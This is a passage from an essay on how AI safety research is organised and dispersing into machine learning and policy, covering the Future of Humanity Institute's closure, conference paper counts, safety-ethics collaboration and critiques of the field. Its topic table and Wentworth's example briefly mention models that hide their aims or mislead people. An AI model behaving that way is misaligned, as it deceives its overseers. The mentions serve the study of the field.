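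Bostrom, who wanted to be free to follow new questions, complained to Ough that when the faculty's specialist in ancient philosophy retired after 40 years, the faculty would simply hire another. Yet replacing specialists in this way is a large part of why universities still teach ancient philosophy. FHI moved from the ethics of human enhancement to AI in a few years, which a department with permanent posts could hardly have done, but no one at Oxford had promised to appoint a successor to Bostrom.

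The BCL closed when its grants ran out, but FHI closed with money unspent and its founder still at work. Bostrom was abroad writing a book when the university announced the closure. A university can evidently close an institute that its donors and director would both have continued. FHI's leaders had considered moving to one of Oxford's colleges, to the physics faculty or out of the university. But staff valued the connection with Oxford, and none of the plans succeeded.

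The largest team at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) left before the institute closed, becoming the independent Centre for the Governance of AI in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. One early member, Jade Leung, later became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Jan Leike also worked at FHI before he went to OpenAI and Anthropic. In its closing statement, FHI noted that AI companies, governments, nonprofits and academic centres now study subjects that had once barely survived in a single philosophy department. Many of its people therefore stayed in AI safety after they left. Newcomers lost more, because few other places offered a lawyer or a zoologist two paid years to learn the subject among specialists.

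### New posts and willing supervisors

Other universities have been more welcoming. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic". By late 2025 she was about to move from a research post at Harvard to a professorship at Boston University.

Students' interest in the subject can also change what existing professors work on. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers had pushed some researchers in natural language processing to take up mechanistic interpretability. They added, not very seriously, that funders needed people to give grants to. A university can gain supervisors much faster this way than by creating new posts, and these supervisors already know how to publish papers and examine a thesis.

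A natural language processing professor who takes up interpretability still belongs to that field, and may return to other problems when students lose interest. As with Russell's post at Berkeley, the department doesn't have to choose a successor who cares about AI safety. An endowed chair in alignment would give the subject more protection, as long as the university agreed to keep the chair for that subject.

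## Movement of AI safety work into machine learning and policy

Professors who take up interpretability while staying in natural language processing add to AI safety research, but not to the number of people who would call AI safety their field. Conference papers give some idea of how common this has become.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, in a fairly narrow sense centred on misalignment and the most advanced models; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety.

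| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences grew more than fourfold over this period, while the number of safety papers rose more than a hundredfold. The 2026 row excludes NeurIPS because it meets at the end of the year. This has little effect on the percentage, since the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers.

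The classification is a bigger worry, because a model that reads only abstracts depends on how authors describe their work, and the line between safety and a neighbouring subject such as truthfulness is fuzzy. Authors may also mention safety more often now that it is fashionable. The earlier count in *Whose Safety?* used a different group of venues and gave nearly the same share for 2025, 6.4 per cent. That makes the trend more believable, though fashionable wording could have raised both figures.

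### Who writes the papers

The count also included a search of the full papers for links to any of a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A link could be an author's affiliation or a line in the acknowledgments. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text could be retrieved had one, or 16 per cent.

Between those two years, the number of papers with a visible link to the listed organisations rose by 145, and the number without one rose by 800. About 85 per cent of the growth therefore came from researchers with no visible link to those organisations.

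Nine papers are too few to give a reliable starting percentage, and the figure for 2026 is a lower bound because the search covered only the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgments. Even if the search missed as many links as it found, only 300 of the 954 papers, or 31 per cent, would have a link, and people outside the listed organisations would still have written most of the research. Some of these people may read the Alignment Forum regularly, but their jobs and salaries come from elsewhere.

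MATS led more of the papers than any other organisation on the list, with 48, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The ranking slightly overstates MATS's role, because it credits MATS with papers that only thanked the programme in their acknowledgements. Companies appear more often as partners, with Google DeepMind having authors on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

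Philanthropic money is far more concentrated. Authors credited Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in 120 papers. The next most credited funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. The 120 papers are only about 5 per cent of the total, so if Coefficient Giving closed, most authors at these conferences would still have a salary and a laboratory, though many safety nonprofits would be in trouble. The BCL never had such protection. This protection covers only the topics that machine-learning researchers choose to study.

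### Popular and neglected topics

The language model also gave each safety paper one of 17 topics. The table has the six largest and four of the smaller ones.

| Topic | Roughly what it studies | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a network arrives at its answers | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to do what people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to make a model fail | 298 |
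| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Measures that keep a model from giving harmful help | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI whose work people can't easily check | 164 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that hide their aims or mislead people | 34 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 27 |
| Control | Preventing harm from models that may be misaligned | 9 |
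| Model organisms | Models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it | 5 |

The top four topics account for 73 per cent of the papers. Agent foundations, control and model organisms together account for less than 2 per cent. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

Some of the gaps are smaller than they look. Each paper is counted under only one topic, so a control study that tests a monitoring system may be among the 53 papers on monitoring. The count also omits workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much safety research appears. The conferences do publish work on control, including an influential 2024 ICML paper by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and two colleagues.

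The scarcity of agent foundations papers at the conferences is harder to attribute to the subject being new, because MIRI had been working on it for years before the count begins. Its papers tend to present theorems about idealised agents rather than trained models or improved scores. The Alignment Journal's scope suits such work much better.

### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety could also disperse by merging into a wider field concerned with all of AI's harms. Its closest neighbour in that field would be AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI), Roytburg and Miller examined how often people in the two fields write together.

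They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model classified as relevant. Each paper's score was the share of its keywords that concerned safety, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75 and count as mixed. Only 609 papers were mixed, and the rest were split almost equally between safety and ethics.

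Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written with whom, leaving out authors with a single paper. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined people from the same field. They also checked how many pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected through shared co-authors within five steps. The figure was 16.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the authors' labels at random.

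One study calls the division a schism and the links across it fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. The figure is still 52.9 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the ordinary shape of such networks, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else. Just over half of the authors in the study also had a mixed record. The two communities are separate, but the boundary is easier to cross than the word "schism" suggests.

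The study compares safety with ethics, so it can't show how far safety authors have blended into the rest of machine learning. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) offers a clue in how it collected papers. It took its AI ethics papers from the proceedings of that field's two main conferences, both founded in 2018. It found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone, so it combined an earlier dataset with papers from 35 organisations and various individuals. Safety researchers who want peer review mostly have to publish in venues that aren't dedicated to their field.

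Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They want researchers to work on these problems together while acknowledging which disagreements will remain. They also warn that groups that share a conference but keep to parallel sessions may rediscover each other's ideas without citing them. The Santa Fe researchers did much the same with ideas from cybernetics.

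### Careers in policy

No one seems to have published a comparable count for policy. Conference papers are a poor substitute because only 26 of the 2,328 safety papers were about policy and governance, and people who work on policy write mainly for officials. McAleese estimates that there are 500 non-technical workers but does not trace where they came from or where they go next. The MATS figure of 75 per cent covers all alumni who stayed in the field, regardless of employer.

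Individual careers suggest that people who move into policy often stay in AI safety. Jade Leung, Paul Christiano and Miles Brundage all took up government or policy work without leaving the field. But they are prominent people who could choose their next job. A less well-known graduate who joins a ministry might work on AI for two years and then on energy prices for the next five.

A policy job can also change while the same person holds it. At one of the renamed government institutes, for example, someone hired to study loss of control could end up working mostly on cyberattacks. Their employer would still count them as AI staff, and their work might be useful, but one fewer person would be working on alignment.

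Division within the field may also affect the advice governments get. Roytburg and Miller argue that safety and ethics researchers each give policymakers an incomplete account of alignment. They say that international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics don't deal with long-term catastrophic risks. An official who had worked in both communities could perhaps correct this, which is one reason to welcome some movement between them.

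### Safety as ordinary engineering

Pushmeet Kohli, a research leader at Google DeepMind, has argued that making AI robust and reliable is part of making it work at all, just as civil engineers keep bridges standing themselves rather than leaving it to a separate profession. Stuart Russell wants students to think about human values in AI as fusion researchers think about containing a reactor's fuel, which is necessary for the reactor to work, according to the security company Sophos.

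If they are right, a separate field of AI safety is a sign that AI is immature, and its absorption into AI would be a success. Some dispersal was always part of the plan. Transformer credits a handful of established academics, including Russell, with bringing alignment to mainstream machine-learning researchers. Researchers responded quickly, and by the end of March 2015 about 300 research groups had applied for grants funded by Elon Musk, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

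In that interview Russell also gave a commercial reason to expect engineers to take up the work. A household robot has to understand a good deal about what people value. If one robot found no food in the fridge and cooked the family's cat for dinner, customers would stop buying robots. He therefore saw "a huge economic incentive to get it right". AI companies' decisions to move staff and pause training after the security incidents of 2026 partly support him.

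*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes Joshua Achiam, who later led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, as saying in 2021 that rejecting other fields' safety practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very clever people have made. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* argues for a broader field on political grounds. People who may never agree on the probability of extinction can still agree that a driverless car should obey the speed limit. Security specialists, ethicists and safety engineers would also find that their expertise counted.

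The weak point in all this is that methods that work on today's systems may not work on much more capable ones. Russell himself didn't know whether systems that behaved well would continue to do so as they became more intelligent. A bridge engineer knows what load the bridge must carry, and can test a steel beam without worrying that it will behave differently after the test. Nobody has a comparable specification for a system that can outthink its designers. A joke in the reply to Achiam is that almost no one in alignment is even calling for one. Russell has also remarked that bridges, unlike some AI systems, don't think or take part in a democracy.

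Cybernetics gives mixed evidence on whether useful ideas survive without a field of their own. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook page *Cybernetics*, calls it a science that seems to have "dissolved into the others". His example is *Spikes*, a book on how nerve cells carry information, which he thinks people would once have hailed as a masterpiece of biological cybernetics. It now counts as good neuroscience, and neuroscience has lost nothing from the change of label.

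Shalizi wrote most of that page in the 1990s. In 2021 he added that he had been too optimistic in assuming that basic lessons, such as the need for a working feedback channel, were common knowledge wherever they were useful. A specialist field might have kept teaching those lessons to people who didn't know they needed them.

### Wentworth's "postmortem"

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the hardest questions are already disappearing from the field. His *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most of his colleagues to the drunk in the old joke who dropped his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

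He explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, have similar training and a few months of funding. Alice works on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when its visible outputs mislead. She learns why this is so difficult, sees that she has made no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. He gets some small results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. If this happens a few hundred times, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not his problem matters.

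Wentworth thinks companies also favor some safety theories over others, because a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI first will listen to the safety researcher whose theory seems to permit it. Individual researchers shy away from problems with no obvious starting point, and then find reasons to prefer easier ones.

His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist. He blames the field's reliance on student effective altruism clubs, because he thinks most of their members lack the background to see how to approach the hard problems. He also wants the new recruits to form a community largely separate from the current field.

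The post annoyed many readers. One objected that Wentworth had no good grounds for treating Alice's problem as hopeless or Bob's as trivial, and that researchers often give up at the first apparent obstacle. A later reviewer said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows and that much of what he called streetlighting was a sensible choice of problems people could make progress on. An organiser of ILIAD, the theory conference Wentworth had praised, answered with a parody about a researcher who prefers provocation to finding out what his colleagues do.

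Leo Gao made the most useful reply, in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*. Critics of language model research once insisted that neural networks were missing the essence of language. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed an early paper on how models improve with scale, but both turned out to be important. Gao argues that work that looks like a distraction from a problem may be the first step toward solving it. But his example also implies that the attention of mainstream researchers was a bad guide to what mattered.

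Gao suggested that interpretability might turn out to be on the route to solving the core problems, and Wentworth largely agreed. He said that most of the work was poor, but that the field might plausibly handle those problems if it had about ten times as long as the world seems to have. Interpretability is also the largest safety topic at the main conferences, so the mainstream has put the most people on a subject that one of its harshest critics considers promising. His complaint applies better to the next few topics in the table.

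Wentworth's account fits agent foundations best, since the subject yields few quick results and has few papers at the conferences. But the conference figures can't establish whether researchers avoid it because it is hard or because they think it won't help. Another commenter argued that theorists lack reliable feedback, so without some contact with real systems they could produce elegant mathematics for years and never learn that it was useless.

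### The cost of guarding a core

The American Society for Cybernetics once tried something like the separation that Wentworth recommends. Its members had come to think second-order cybernetics was the most important part of their subject. Von Foerster defined it as the cybernetics of observing systems, as opposed to observed ones. For example, someone using ordinary cybernetics to study a family might trace how a father's anger and a son's disobedience feed each other. A second-order cybernetician would also ask how the therapist's presence affects what the family does and what the therapist notices.

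In the 1980s, members of the American Society for Cybernetics taught the difference between first-order and second-order cybernetics in tutorials before systems conferences, hoping to start a scientific revolution. At a 1987 meeting in St. Gallen, Switzerland, they decided to concentrate almost entirely on second-order cybernetics. By Umpleby's figures, the decision left the society with about a hundred members and may have driven away up to three-quarters of its membership.

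The members who remained had a clear agenda, and their ideas attracted strong interest in Europe. But the ideas also spread without the society's help. They had already influenced family therapy in the 1970s, and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann later introduced many European social scientists to autopoiesis, Maturana's theory from the BCL. By the early 1990s some of the society's own members wanted to end the revolution and return to ordinary research. The society's narrowing had kept its core distinct but had also driven away people who might have supplied students, subscriptions and allies.

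MIRI's history also suggests that a field's core can lose credibility if it depends on one isolated group and that group loses credibility. A theorist whom MIRI once supported wrote under Wentworth's post that the institute had made solid contributions but had become something of an echo chamber and paid too little attention to earlier research. When MIRI lost hope in its own programme, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed.

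A field can protect its core without shrinking. The society had nowhere else to send the engineers and managers it lost interest in, whereas an author whose paper falls outside the Alignment Journal's scope can still submit it to AAAI or ICML. A protected core could also be cheap. Employing 20 full-time theorists at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, about 4 per cent of what Coefficient Giving has been spending annually. The other 96 per cent could go to work that machine learning researchers and governments are more ready to adopt.

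Dispersal into other fields seems a much smaller loss for some AI safety topics than for others. If interpretability became an ordinary part of machine learning, it would probably gain researchers, and the main risk would be that they forgot why it mattered for safety. If agent foundations dispersed, the work might stop, because no other field has shown much interest in continuing it. How serious that would be depends on whether the work is as important as its theorists believe, and their colleagues are far from agreeing that it is.

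Such a topic would need more than money to keep going. A doctoral student in physics commented on the post that they wanted to help but knew of no way in except MATS, which they feared would lead them to the easier problems. Another commenter pointed out that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling to a theory. Someone replied that funders would find it hard to decide whom to support if good work may have nothing to show for years. Two officials were willing to fund the BCL despite that uncertainty, and it never found replacements for them.
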